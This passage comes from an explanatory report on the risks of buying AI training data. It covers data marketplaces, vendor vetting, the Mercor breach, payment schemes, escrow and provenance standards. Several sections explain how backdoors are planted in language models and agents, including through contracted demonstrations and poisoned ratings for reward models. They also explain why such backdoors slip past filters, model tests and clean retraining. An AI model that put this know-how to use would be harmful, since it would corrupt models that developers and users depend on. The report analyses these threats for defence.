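The main argument that marketplaces deter attackers is that attackers would have to identify themselves and do a lot of work. A vendor may interview applicants, check their documents and pay into a bank account, all of which leave evidence. The attacker also has to keep doing convincing work to avoid dismissal. If each expert task takes three hours, 250 poisoned ones would take 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, though a chatbot would shorten this considerably. The vendor also has a strong reason not to take part, since it could lose its customers if an attack were proven.

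However, an attacker who gets past these checks avoids most of the losses that Graf and colleagues measured. The data doesn't have to be crawled or pass through a junk filter that discards 94% of it. The developer also asked for the data and probably trusts it more than web data. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as "usually privately curated and safe". Souly and colleagues are more cautious, noting that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, and that researchers have studied this possibility less.

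Timing also helps an attacker who contributes post-training data, because that poison has fewer clean training stages to survive than poison from the web. The contributor may also work in the format that the finished model will use. Hu and colleagues found that web documents imitating conversations with an agent worked much less well than those written as ordinary prose (3.2% against 92.7% for the file-path trigger). Their attacker had to guess the format, and they think clean post-training on similar conversations may overwrite the pattern. Both problems would be smaller for a contributor to the post-training set.

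The deterrents probably work well against a professional who applies under their own name and wants more work. They would do much less to stop a government that can supply false documents and place several people with one vendor. They also weaken with each subcontractor. In the Chinese order of 100,000 answers, the developer contracted with a firm three steps removed from the students, and the rate for the students' work was too low to cover background checks. Someone who wrote 250 of those answers might be impossible to identify later.

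A free dataset hub gives an attacker some advantages of both routes. Uploading costs almost nothing, and a vendor who repackages the dataset makes it look reputable. The buyer would then have a contract with a firm that knows no more about who created the dataset than someone who scraped it from the web would.

### Poisoned ratings and deliberate sabotage

Ratings can also carry a backdoor. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If raters consistently prefer bad answers when a trigger is present, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to the chatbot. Souly and colleagues cite experiments that planted backdoors through reward models, and others that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preferences without a separate reward model.

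A rater who only compares answers to other people's prompts cannot insert a trigger and has to wait for a suitable prompt to turn up. Contributors who write the prompts themselves can insert one, so an attacker who wants to poison ratings this way needs a job that includes writing prompts.

At least one rater, a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose the worst answers on purpose to harm the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

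They may be right about the overall effect. If 300 people do equal amounts of work and one of them always picks the worst answer, about 0.3% of the ratings are bad. But that small share may not prevent a backdoor if planting one depends on the number of bad examples rather than their proportion. At two minutes per rating, one person can produce 250 in little more than a working day. Nothing in the contractor's account suggests an attempt to plant a backdoor, but the amount of work would not have prevented one.

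Occasional sabotage is also harder to detect than constant sabotage. A vendor that gives the same comparisons to several raters will soon notice someone who always disagrees with the rest. But a rater who gives 250 bad answers among 10,000 and is careful with the others lowers their agreement rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, which could easily pass for normal variation.

### The Mercor breach

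An attacker could also break into a vendor's systems from outside. In late March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI services. The code was designed to steal passwords and access keys from machines that installed it. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had got a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on a security scanner, and the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes.

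Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people may have been exposed. In June, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. That is compatible with the 40,000 figure, which would be less than 1% of five million.

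Mercor's customers also worried that the stolen files might have revealed how they select data, what instructions they give labellers and how they train their models. Mercor said the effect on customer data was limited because many customers use their own platforms, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later said it had ended the relationship. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects.

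The threat of losing customers is therefore real, but Mercor recovered quickly. By July it was telling investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach, as Dina reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026). In November its chief executive, Foody, announced a $750 million funding round at that valuation.

These accounts describe theft and don't mention altered training data. But someone who can copy files can sometimes change them too, and a change to 250 records would be much harder to notice than the theft of four terabytes. The stolen material could also help with a later attack. Labelling instructions would show an attacker what an acceptable task looks like, and another person's identity documents might help them get hired.

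Checks on contributors do not prevent this type of intrusion, which keeps happening. In October 2026, an attacker got malicious code into LiteLLM again, using a key that its developers had accidentally published in May and failed to cancel. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised package.

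### Has anyone poisoned a dataset that a developer bought?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of a working backdoor planted in purchased data. The experiments show that poisoning is feasible, and the contractor's account shows that at least one person inside the industry has wanted to do damage.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because few people are able to look for them. Carlini and colleagues could look for real attacks on two image datasets because the lists of image addresses were public. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The one match in the smaller dataset belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and a search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious. Outsiders cannot run a similar search on a private dataset. A developer that found a backdoor might also keep quiet, to protect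 its reputation or because its contract with the vendor is confidential.

### Can a developer detect the poison?

Hashes catch the image swaps that Carlini and colleagues describe. They would also reveal changes that a hacker made to a vendor's files after the vendor recorded their hashes. They can't detect poison that was already in the data when someone first computed the hash, such as poison that a contributor wrote.

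Ordinary filters are not much better at spotting poison. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Some developers also have an AI rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured a company survived.

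A detector designed for poison could do better, but it would have to be very accurate to work on the web. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into a collection and needs 250 for the attack to work, the detector has to remove more than 90% of them while leaving most clean documents alone. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean text would produce 10,000 false alarms in 10 million documents. It would produce about 10 in an order of 10,000 tasks, which a person could read in a day or two. The buyer of a small dataset could also use a much more sensitive detector that wrongly flags 5% of the tasks, and have experts review about 500.

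It is harder to say how many planted tasks such a detector would catch. Hu and colleagues explain why filters would struggle with their documents, which contain no suspicious format and, with the file-path trigger, no unusual string. But they don't measure how often a detector would find them. A detection rate measured in a laboratory would also apply only to the backdoors tested, and an attacker can design a different one. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that the data are safe.

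Testing the trained model can also miss the poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the largest poisoned and clean models scored 58.5% and 58.3% on general tests before post-training. After post-training, the poisoned agents were about as good at ordinary command-line tasks as the clean ones. Even a nearly correct guess at the trigger may reveal nothing. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. A trigger made of two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 2.5 billion pairs.

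A developer might instead try to remove a backdoor by training further on clean data, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a clean round of DPO barely changed the success rate for the file-path trigger (from 92.0% to 91.3%). *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training reduced a backdoor from an earlier stage almost to zero, but warns that the backdoor only appears to be removed. It considers attackers who poison more than one stage of post-training. A vendor that sells a developer both demonstrations and ratings would have access to two stages, so splitting those orders between unrelated vendors might make such an attack harder.

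Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, so they recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Whatever the trigger, their agent eventually has to issue the harmful command, and separate software can block that command or ask a person to approve it. The same approach would work for the accounting model. A payment system that rejects any invoice without a second signature would stop the payment even if the model approved the poisoned invoice. The approach would work less well for a backdoor that adds a subtle flaw to a long piece of code, because there may be no single action that looks dangerous.

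## Can payment rules and seller ratings drive out bad sellers?

Besides looking for bad records, a marketplace can try to make selling them unprofitable. It can pay sellers according to how much their data improve a model, publish seller ratings, or withhold payment until the buyer has tested the data. These methods work only if someone eventually notices the fault, so they work better against wrong labels than against backdoors.

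### Paying for what the data add

The ablation runs described earlier undervalue sellers whose data overlap. In this invented example, a developer's model scores 60% on a test, and data from three sellers would raise the score as follows.

| Data used | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 12 |
| B | 72% | 12 |
| C | 66% | 6 |
| A and B | 75% | 15 |
| A and C | 78% | 18 |
| B and C | 78% | 18 |
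| A, B and C | 81% | 21 |

A and B sell similar data, so whichever the developer adds second contributes only 3 points. If the developer pays $1,000 for each point the model would lose without a seller's data, A and B get $3,000 each and C gets $6,000, even though C's data alone are only half as useful as A's or B's alone. The sellers receive $12,000 in total for a gain of 21 points.

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint earnings in game theory, avoids this. The marketplace adds the sellers one at a time, records how much each one improves the model, and averages the results over every possible order. A adds 12 points when it comes before B and 3 when it comes after, so its value is 7.5. B's value is also 7.5 and C's is 6, which adds up to 21. In general, the value of seller i is

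Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of sellers, v(S) is the gain from the data of a group S, |S| is the number of sellers in the group, and the sum covers every group without i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) explains that this is the only rule that pays out the whole gain, pays equally useful sellers the same, pays nothing for data that never help, and adds up correctly across several tasks. But the exact calculation needs a model for every combination of sellers. With 20 sellers, that means about a million models, compared with 21 for leaving out one seller at a time. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the work by averaging over a random selection of orders. Noise in test scores could also easily hide the difference between A's 7.5 points and C's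 6.

### Selling the same data twice

Suppose A lists a copy of its data under a second name. B now comes before both of A's listings in only a third of the orders, so B's value falls from 7.5 to 6. A's two listings earn 4.5 each, or 9 in total. With nine copies, A would earn about 11.2. The developer pays the same total, so A's extra money comes entirely from B. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when datasets overlap in this way, copying never reduces a seller's total Shapley payment.

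Agarwal and colleagues propose paying sellers less the more their data resemble other sellers' data. They multiply each seller's Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the total similarity to the other datasets (an identical dataset counts as 1) and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the result for two sellers with identical data and λ = 1.

| | A's share of revenue | B's share | Not paid out |
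|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Shapley value, after A lists a copy | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| With the penalty | 18% | 18% | 63% |
| With the penalty, after A lists a copy | 9% | 5% | 86% |

Copying now halves A's income, so A has no reason to do it. But sellers no longer receive all the revenue, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable if the marketplace doesn't know who its sellers are. If A copies anyway, B also loses three quarters of its income, even though it did nothing wrong. If the marketplace keeps the money it doesn't pay out, it earns more when sellers copy.

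Another approach is to group near-identical records from different accounts and value each group once, as *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes. In a test with eight small sellers, a seller who spread copies over several accounts earned 1.74 times an honest seller's income under the Shapley value, and 0.96 times after the grouping.

Grouping doesn't help if a seller splits one dataset between accounts without repeating any records. Splitting pays when the parts are useful mainly in combination. When two sellers' data are worthless apart, each gets half of the gain. If one of them splits its data into two parts that are both essential, the three accounts get a third each and that seller collects two thirds. In Burnat and Davidson's test, splitting a dataset three ways raised income by about 60% with or without grouping, and only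 knowing who owned the accounts prevented the increase. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) avoids the problem by valuing individual records and adding up each seller's total, but the marketplace would still have to recognise copies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a seller can make this difficult by altering a dataset or mixing parts of it with other data.

Payment by contribution may also be too lenient on bad work. In Burnat and Davidson's test, a seller with corrupted labels still earned 57% of an honest seller's income. In the earlier accounting example, a careful task cost the vendor $60, a chatbot's version cost $5, and the price was $68. If the price of the chatbot's version fell to 57% of $68, or about $39, the careless vendor would still make a profit of about $34 per task, compared with $8 for the careful vendor.

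Sellers can also lie about their costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) shows that sellers gain from misstating their costs if the marketplace uses those costs to decide how much to buy and then pays by Shapley value. Other payment formulas remove this incentive, but they give sellers no reason to be honest about what the data contain.

### When the model survives and the wrong sellers get paid

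Organisations such as hospitals often can't hand over their records, but they could train the buyer's model on them and sell the resulting update, a list of changes to the model's internal settings. No marketplace for such updates operates at scale yet, but *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) tests how well one might work.

The broker in such a market cannot see the records, so it has to judge sellers by their updates. It could use one of the filters researchers have designed to protect a shared model from attackers, and pay each seller whose update the filter accepts. Song and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the model survives an attack and whether the market pays the sellers who helped.

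They compared simple averaging, which accepts every update, with 11 more elaborate rules on five datasets. Three of the ten sellers were malicious and put a backdoor into half of their data. The buyer held data equal to a tenth of the training set for comparison. Six of the 11 rules limit or reweight updates without ever rejecting a seller, so everyone gets paid. The table gives the percentages of honest and malicious sellers that four of the others paid, averaged over all rounds. (The fifth, Bulyan, had too few usable rounds on three of the datasets.)

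| Rule (honest / malicious sellers paid, %) | Photographs | Handwriting | Hospital discharges | Purchases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 18 / 59 | 43 / 0 | 43 / 0 | 22 / 48 | 24 / 44 |
| FLTrust | 99 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| MartFL | 63 / 42 | 69 / 39 | 53 / 57 | 92 / 5 | 81 / 55 |
| DeepSight | 95 / 93 | 90 / 83 | 91 / 85 | 100 / 78 | 88 / 99 |

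On the photographs, the backdoor worked 80% of the time under FLTrust, and nearly all the malicious sellers got paid. A buyer looking only at accuracy would still have been satisfied, because FLTrust produced a slightly more accurate model than simple averaging (48% against 46%). Under Multi-Krum, malicious sellers got paid three times as often as honest ones, and the model's accuracy fell to 19%.

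Some results were better than the paper's pessimistic conclusions suggest. On the handwriting data, Multi-Krum paid no malicious sellers and reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 5%, while lowering accuracy by one point. However, it also left more than half of the honest sellers unpaid. MartFL separated honest from malicious sellers well on the purchase data, but accuracy fell from 49% to 21%.

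Honest sellers lose out because these filters mostly measure agreement. If nine clinics treat adults and one treats children, the children's clinic will send an unusual update, and a filter may reject it even if the buyer wanted data on children. A malicious seller can design its update to look typical. When several malicious accounts coordinated to do this, MartFL accepted 80% of their updates, and 98% if they knew exactly what a typical honest update looked like. Adding random noise to protect patients' privacy makes honest sellers' updates look even more unusual. At the strictest privacy setting, the share of honest sellers that FLTrust paid fell from nearly 100% to 51%.

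An attacker working alone can learn to do this by trial and error. In two runs against MartFL, the attacker needed 11 and 20 rounds to learn what the filter accepts, and then got about 60% of updates accepted. Song and colleagues put the break-even point at about 31 rounds, when the attacker has made up the income missed while learning. This is simply twice the average learning time, and an attacker with no costs would profit from the first payment. FLTrust accepted the same attacker's updates from the start.

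Unpaid sellers may also leave, as in Akerlof's market. Song and colleagues simulated a series of five tasks in which honest sellers quit after several unpaid rounds in a row and malicious sellers always stayed. With MartFL, only malicious sellers remained at the end if honest sellers quit after two unpaid rounds, while 39% of the remaining sellers were malicious if honest sellers waited for five. Paying sellers by contribution would not have solved the problem, because an approximate Shapley value credited malicious sellers with 49% of the value, although they made up 30% of the sellers. This is probably because half of their data was clean and the buyer's test did not contain the trigger.

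A buyer of ordinary records is better off, because an expert can read an unusual record and see that it is genuine. But software that discards records unlike the rest could still remove genuine ones, such as the only accounting task that involves a rare tax rule.

### Ratings

Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, simulated ten years of trade between 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of factory data. They compared a market without scores to markets that used one of five ways of turning buyers' reviews into a score. Average quality was highest without scores and lowest with a score based on PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. The PageRank-based score directed most sales to a few sellers.

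This is poor evidence that ratings harm quality. The simulated buyers can see each dataset's quality before they buy, so a score can only distract them, whereas real buyers need ratings because quality is hidden. Yamamoto and Hayashi also assume that the sellers who try to build trust have the worst data, with an average accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.80 for those who focus on quality. They include no sellers who try to cheat, and they did not test how much the results depend on their settings.

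A more basic weakness of ratings is that they can come too late. If a buyer needs six months to discover wrong labels and the seller takes one new order a week, about 26 buyers will have paid before the first bad review. A seller could also do careful work until it has a good score and then cut costs. Ratings are even less effective against backdoors, since a buyer who doesn't know about one may give the seller top marks. And a small seller with a bad score can open a new account.

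### Escrow and deposits

A seller may deliver inferior data after being paid, or a buyer may refuse to pay after receiving the data. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer has tested the data. The seller then has to trust the buyer's test. Because the buyer could report a falsely low score to avoid paying, a neutral party might have to run the test or settle disputes. *D2M* (2025) proposes a marketplace with arbiters for this purpose.

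A seller might also submit good data for testing and then deliver something worse. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces*, designed a system to prevent this without a broker:

1. Each seller gives the buyer a small sample, which the buyer uses to train a model that predicts how useful a dataset would be.
2. The buyer's and sellers' computers jointly apply that model to the full datasets without revealing them. The buyer receives an estimated value, an encrypted copy of each dataset and a hash of each decryption key.
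3. The buyer places the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, where the seller can collect it only by publishing the key that matches the hash.
4. The seller publishes the key and gets the money, and the buyer decrypts the data.

The buyer therefore receives exactly the data whose value the model estimated. But the model learned from samples the sellers provided, so its estimate may be too high if those samples are unusually good. Tian and colleagues also deal mainly with unlabelled data, so the system would not catch wrong labels.

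The seller can also pay a deposit, which it loses if the buyer discovers a fault. Take an order for 10,000 of the accounting tasks at $68 each, or $680,000. Careful work costs the vendor $600,000 and chatbot work costs $50,000, so cheating saves $550,000. A vendor that loses both the payment and the deposit when caught has no financial reason to cheat if

chance of discovery × (payment + deposit) > $550,000.

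The last column of the table assumes that the test also wrongly condemns 1% of honest deliveries.

| Chance of discovering cheating | Deposit needed | Honest vendor's average loss per order |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | None | $6,800 |
| 50% | $420,000 | $11,000 |
| 10% | $4.8 million | $55,000 |

An honest vendor makes only $80,000 on this order, so a large deposit combined with an unreliable test could drive honest vendors away. Song and colleagues suggest deposits that grow with the claimed size of the dataset, but they did not test the idea, and they warn that it could exclude poorer sellers.

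### If the fault appears after payment

The table shows what each method can do about the three faults.

| Method | Wrong labels | Undisclosed synthetic data | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by contribution | Reduces pay if the errors lower the test score | Reduces pay only if the data help less than human work | Usually has no effect, because the test lacks the trigger |
| Ratings | Reduce future sales once buyers find errors | Reduce future sales if a buyer can show that an AI did the work | Have no effect until someone finds the backdoor |
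| Escrow | Works well if experts redo a random sample before releasing the money | Works if the buyer gets writing logs or other evidence in time | Rarely works, because the backdoor may stay hidden for years |
| Deposit | Adds to the penalty, but often isn't needed | Can make up for a moderate chance of discovery | May not deter an attacker who accepts the loss |

When a contributor poisons the data, the vendor loses the deposit. This gives the vendor a reason to check its contributors more carefully, though it doesn't punish the attacker.

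A marketplace could hold deposits for longer to cover faults that appear late, but this becomes expensive. A vendor that borrowed $4.8 million at 8% interest would pay about $385,000 a year, nearly five times its profit on the order. A cheaper option is to keep good records and demand a refund later. *FedMark-FM* (2026) describes a ledger that stores each seller's estimated value, penalties, payment and hashes of the evidence, so the marketplace can recalculate old payments. The marketplace would still have to get the money back, and the vendor may already have paid most of it to contractors. A refund also wouldn't repair the model, and retraining it without the bad data could cost the developer far more than the data did.

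Company archives are the hardest case because the seller is often closing down. A dissolved startup has no future sales to lose, and it has probably distributed the proceeds to investors and creditors by the time a buyer finds a fault. The broker is likely to be the only firm on the selling side still in business, so it would have to provide any deposit or guarantee.

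## What do dataset documents and provenance standards record, and how reliable are they?

A buyer who wants a refund for a bad dataset has to show what the seller promised. Documentation can establish that, and sometimes it helps the buyer find the fault. But most formats have more fields for rights and origins than for label accuracy, and the buyer usually has to trust what the seller entered.

### The main formats

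The best-known format is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish details of each component. Data cards, from researchers at Google, are similar but more structured summaries. Both are mostly prose for people to read, while newer formats have fixed fields that software can compare.

| Format | Main contents | Where wrong labels might show up |
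|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, maintenance | A question about errors and noise, and the labelling section |
| Data Provenance Standards | Source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use, restrictions | Lineage, if the seller includes the labelling |
| Croissant 1.1 | Required: name, description, licence, web address, creator, date, files. Optional: hashes, processing history, author of each label | Optional descriptions of how people labelled and checked the data |
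| W3C PROV | Things, the activities that produced them, and the people or software responsible | No field of its own, but a check can appear as an activity |
| SPDX 3.0 dataset profile | Collection, preprocessing, size, intended use, known bias, noise | The "noise" field |
| CycloneDX data component | Contents, classification, sensitive data, owners and stewards | The free-text description |

The datasheet's stages come from a Virginia General Assembly brief on AI training data. The eight areas of the Data Provenance Standards come from Bobbitt's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. None of the six formats requires the seller to measure how many labels are wrong.

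The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium, enlisted IBM and 18 other companies to write the Data Provenance Standards, which a committee at the standards body OASIS is now developing further. OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter* set a target of late 2025 for the finished standards, but the committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026. The public had until 12 June to comment, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). Six of the committee's eight voting members approved the draft, and those six came from just three companies: Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data (Bobbitt, 2026, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*).

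Croissant is much more widely used. MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains it, counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, and the hubs Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all support it. Hubs can generate much of this metadata from the files, but *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools that do this fill in only structural fields, such as file types and column names. A dataset can therefore count towards the 700,000 without any information about who made it.

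Version 1.1, released in January 2026, lets the seller record much more. According to MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the history can cover a whole dataset, one file, one column or a single label. It takes its terms from PROV, a general vocabulary from the web standards body W3C. In PROV, an answer is an entity, writing it is an activity, and the doctor or chatbot that wrote it is an agent. The Open Data Institute lists Encord and HumanSignal, which make labelling tools, among Croissant's new adopters. Their adoption could matter more than the number of datasets, because labelling software can record the author of each label as the work happens.

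SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. Both were originally for software and now have fields for datasets. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists CycloneDX's version for machine learning as a ready-made option. A bill of materials is most useful after someone finds a fault in a dataset, because the developer can look up which models used it.

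### One record, filled in

Suppose a vendor, Alder, sells 6,000 medical questions with answers, 150 submitted by each of forty doctors. In 180 of the answers, the dose comes from an outdated guide. One doctor had a chatbot write all 150 of their answers, and another planted 60 answers that recommend an unsafe dose whenever the question mentions a particular clinic. Alder doesn't know any of this and fills in the record as follows.

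| Field | Alder's entry | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Alder Clinical Data | Whether the company exists |
| Licence | AI training allowed, no resale | The contract with Alder, but usually not Alder's agreements with the doctors |
| Source | National prescribing guide, 2024 edition | Whether a later edition changed any doses |
| Collection dates | 2 to 27 March 2026 | Little, without Alder's logs |
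| Method | Written by licensed doctors without AI | Almost nothing |
| Author of each answer | Doctor 01 to Doctor 40 | Whether some doctors' answers are unlike the rest |
| Quality check | A second doctor reviewed 10% and agreed with 99% | The agreement rate, by paying another doctor to repeat the review |
| File hashes | One for each of three files | Whether the delivered files match |
| Known limitations | None | Nothing |

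The source field could reveal the wrong doses before anyone opens a question, because a pharmacist who knows that the guide changed in 2025 can search for the affected drugs. The quality check could miss the errors if the reviewer also relied on the 2024 guide.

The method field is the most relevant one for detecting AI authorship, but here it is false. Alder believes what it wrote, so a penalty for lying would not have helped. The list of authors is more useful because it lets the buyer group the answers by doctor and compare one doctor's with another's. AI detectors do poorly on short passages, but if the answers average 60 words, each doctor's 150 answers provide 9,000 words to test.

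The list of authors does little to expose the first planted answer, but it makes the others much easier to find. A buyer who has found one can read the same doctor's other 149 answers, 59 of which are planted, whereas 149 answers picked at random would include only one or two of the 60. This works only if the buyer recognises the first one as suspicious, and it works less well if the attacker used several names, because the planted answers are then spread over several authors.

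The hashes are the only entry that the buyer can verify completely without outside information, but they can't expose the three faults, which were already in the files when the hashes were computed. They would reveal a later change to the files, unless whoever made it could also change the record. Signing the record makes that harder. Croissant makes hashes optional and recommends omitting them for files that the seller expects to update. This is sensible for a stock-price feed, but buyers who query a live dataset on a seller's account may have no hash to check.

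Most of the record therefore depends on Alder's word, and some of it on what 40 doctors told Alder. Alder could have recorded far less and still complied with Croissant, which requires a creator, a licence and a list of files, but not the source, the method, the authors or the hashes.

### How well do people keep these records?

Researchers have studied licences most closely. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI datasets come from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2024. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences given were wrong. According to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024), this happens partly because information about origins and restrictions gets lost as people repeatedly combine datasets.

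For *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), the Korean laboratory LG AI Research used an AI system to trace 17,429 datasets and other components back through their ancestors and read 8,072 sets of licence terms. Of the 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21%) still allowed it after counting the restrictions on their source material. For example, someone might release a collection under a permissive licence although part of it came from a dataset reserved for research. Wrong labels can also spread from one dataset to another, as Land found when tracing benchmark errors back to older datasets. A record of each dataset's ancestry could therefore help with both problems.

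Entries about labelling may be even less reliable than licence entries, because anyone can compare a licence with the original, but there may be no original for an entry about who wrote the answers. The audited datasets were mostly free, though, and uploaders rarely face consequences for copying a licence carelessly. A vendor with a signed contract has more to lose, so its error rate may be lower. Nobody has published a comparable audit of purchased datasets.

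Other audits measure whether people filled in the documentation. Yang and colleagues examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports their finding that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may come from organisations with more staff. If attention from users leads to better cards, private datasets are at a disadvantage because few people see their cards.

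Arda and colleagues found that the research papers behind 602 datasets covered an average of 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. Names, descriptions and creators were in over 99% of the papers, but fewer than 25% gave the dates when the data were collected. Without those dates, it is harder to tell whether people or AI wrote the text, since a date before late 2022 is one of the few good signs that people did. Papers on robotics datasets covered the fewest fields, 17.7 on average, and papers on question-answering tests covered the most, 21.0.

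People also disagree about what the fields mean. Arda and colleagues had at least three people check each entry in 102 of the papers. The checkers agreed well on simple facts, such as whether a dataset gets live updates, but their agreement on the "publisher" field was no better than chance. Some took the publisher to be the site that hosts the data, while others took it to be the conference or the researchers' employer. In a data marketplace, a seller could just as reasonably list the vendor, the broker or the exchange as the publisher, and a buyer may need that entry to know whom to sue.

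IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a similar problem. IBM staff who tried out the standards had trouble answering whether the data were anonymised, because the answer depends on several legal definitions. IBM recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. Asking for a specific fact would improve other fields too. For example, a form could replace "Were the labels checked?" with "How many did a second doctor redo, and on what date?", which requires a number that someone could later prove false.

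Automatically generated documentation has the same gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 bills of materials generated from models on Hugging Face. Most were moderately complete, and the least complete parts were the descriptive information and the documentation that people have to write. The study covers models, not datasets, but software that builds a bill of materials for a dataset would also have nothing to copy when the seller leaves a field blank.

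### What the law makes developers publish

Two laws now require AI developers to describe their training data to the public. Both apply to the developer and not to the vendor.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the sources of the data, whether the data contain personal or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled against xAI in March and that xAI is appealing. The Institute for Law & AI expects the appeal to affect other transparency laws too, because American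 courts treat requiring a company to publish information about its product as a limit on its speech.

In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The EU's AI Office published a six-page template for this summary in July 2025. It has sections for general information, data sources and data processing, and the sources include public and private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty applied to new models from 2 August 2025, enforcement began a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

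Few developers published a training-data summary before enforcement began. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. In March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four developers had published summaries, all with small or open-source models. The long deadline for older models partly explains this, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that many large developers had released updated models in the meantime. Maynard has since collected the summaries that developers filed and concludes, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, that they are more informative about the state of the regulation than about the models.

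Large developers' statements tend to be general. OpenAI's disclosure under the California law, as Orr describes it, lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes nearly the same list from Mistral and from Google. A purchase of 10,000 accounting tasks would be reported only as data "licensed from third parties". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the EU template for allowing this by requiring only minimal detail about licensed data and accepting broad ranges for dataset sizes.

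Neither law appears to require the names of data vendors. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists kinds of information that developers could disclose and notes which laws require them. It identifies no law that requires disclosure of vendors, contracts or details about data workers. If a vendor were found to have sold chatbot output as doctors' work, the published summaries would not show which models had trained on it.

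Outsiders also have little means of checking a summary. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have learned a document without reproducing it, so a text's absence from the model's output does not show that it was absent from the training data. Outsiders also cannot find out what a developer paid the people who labelled the data by questioning its model. California asks developers about synthetic data, but a developer whose vendor deceived it would honestly report synthetic data as human-made.

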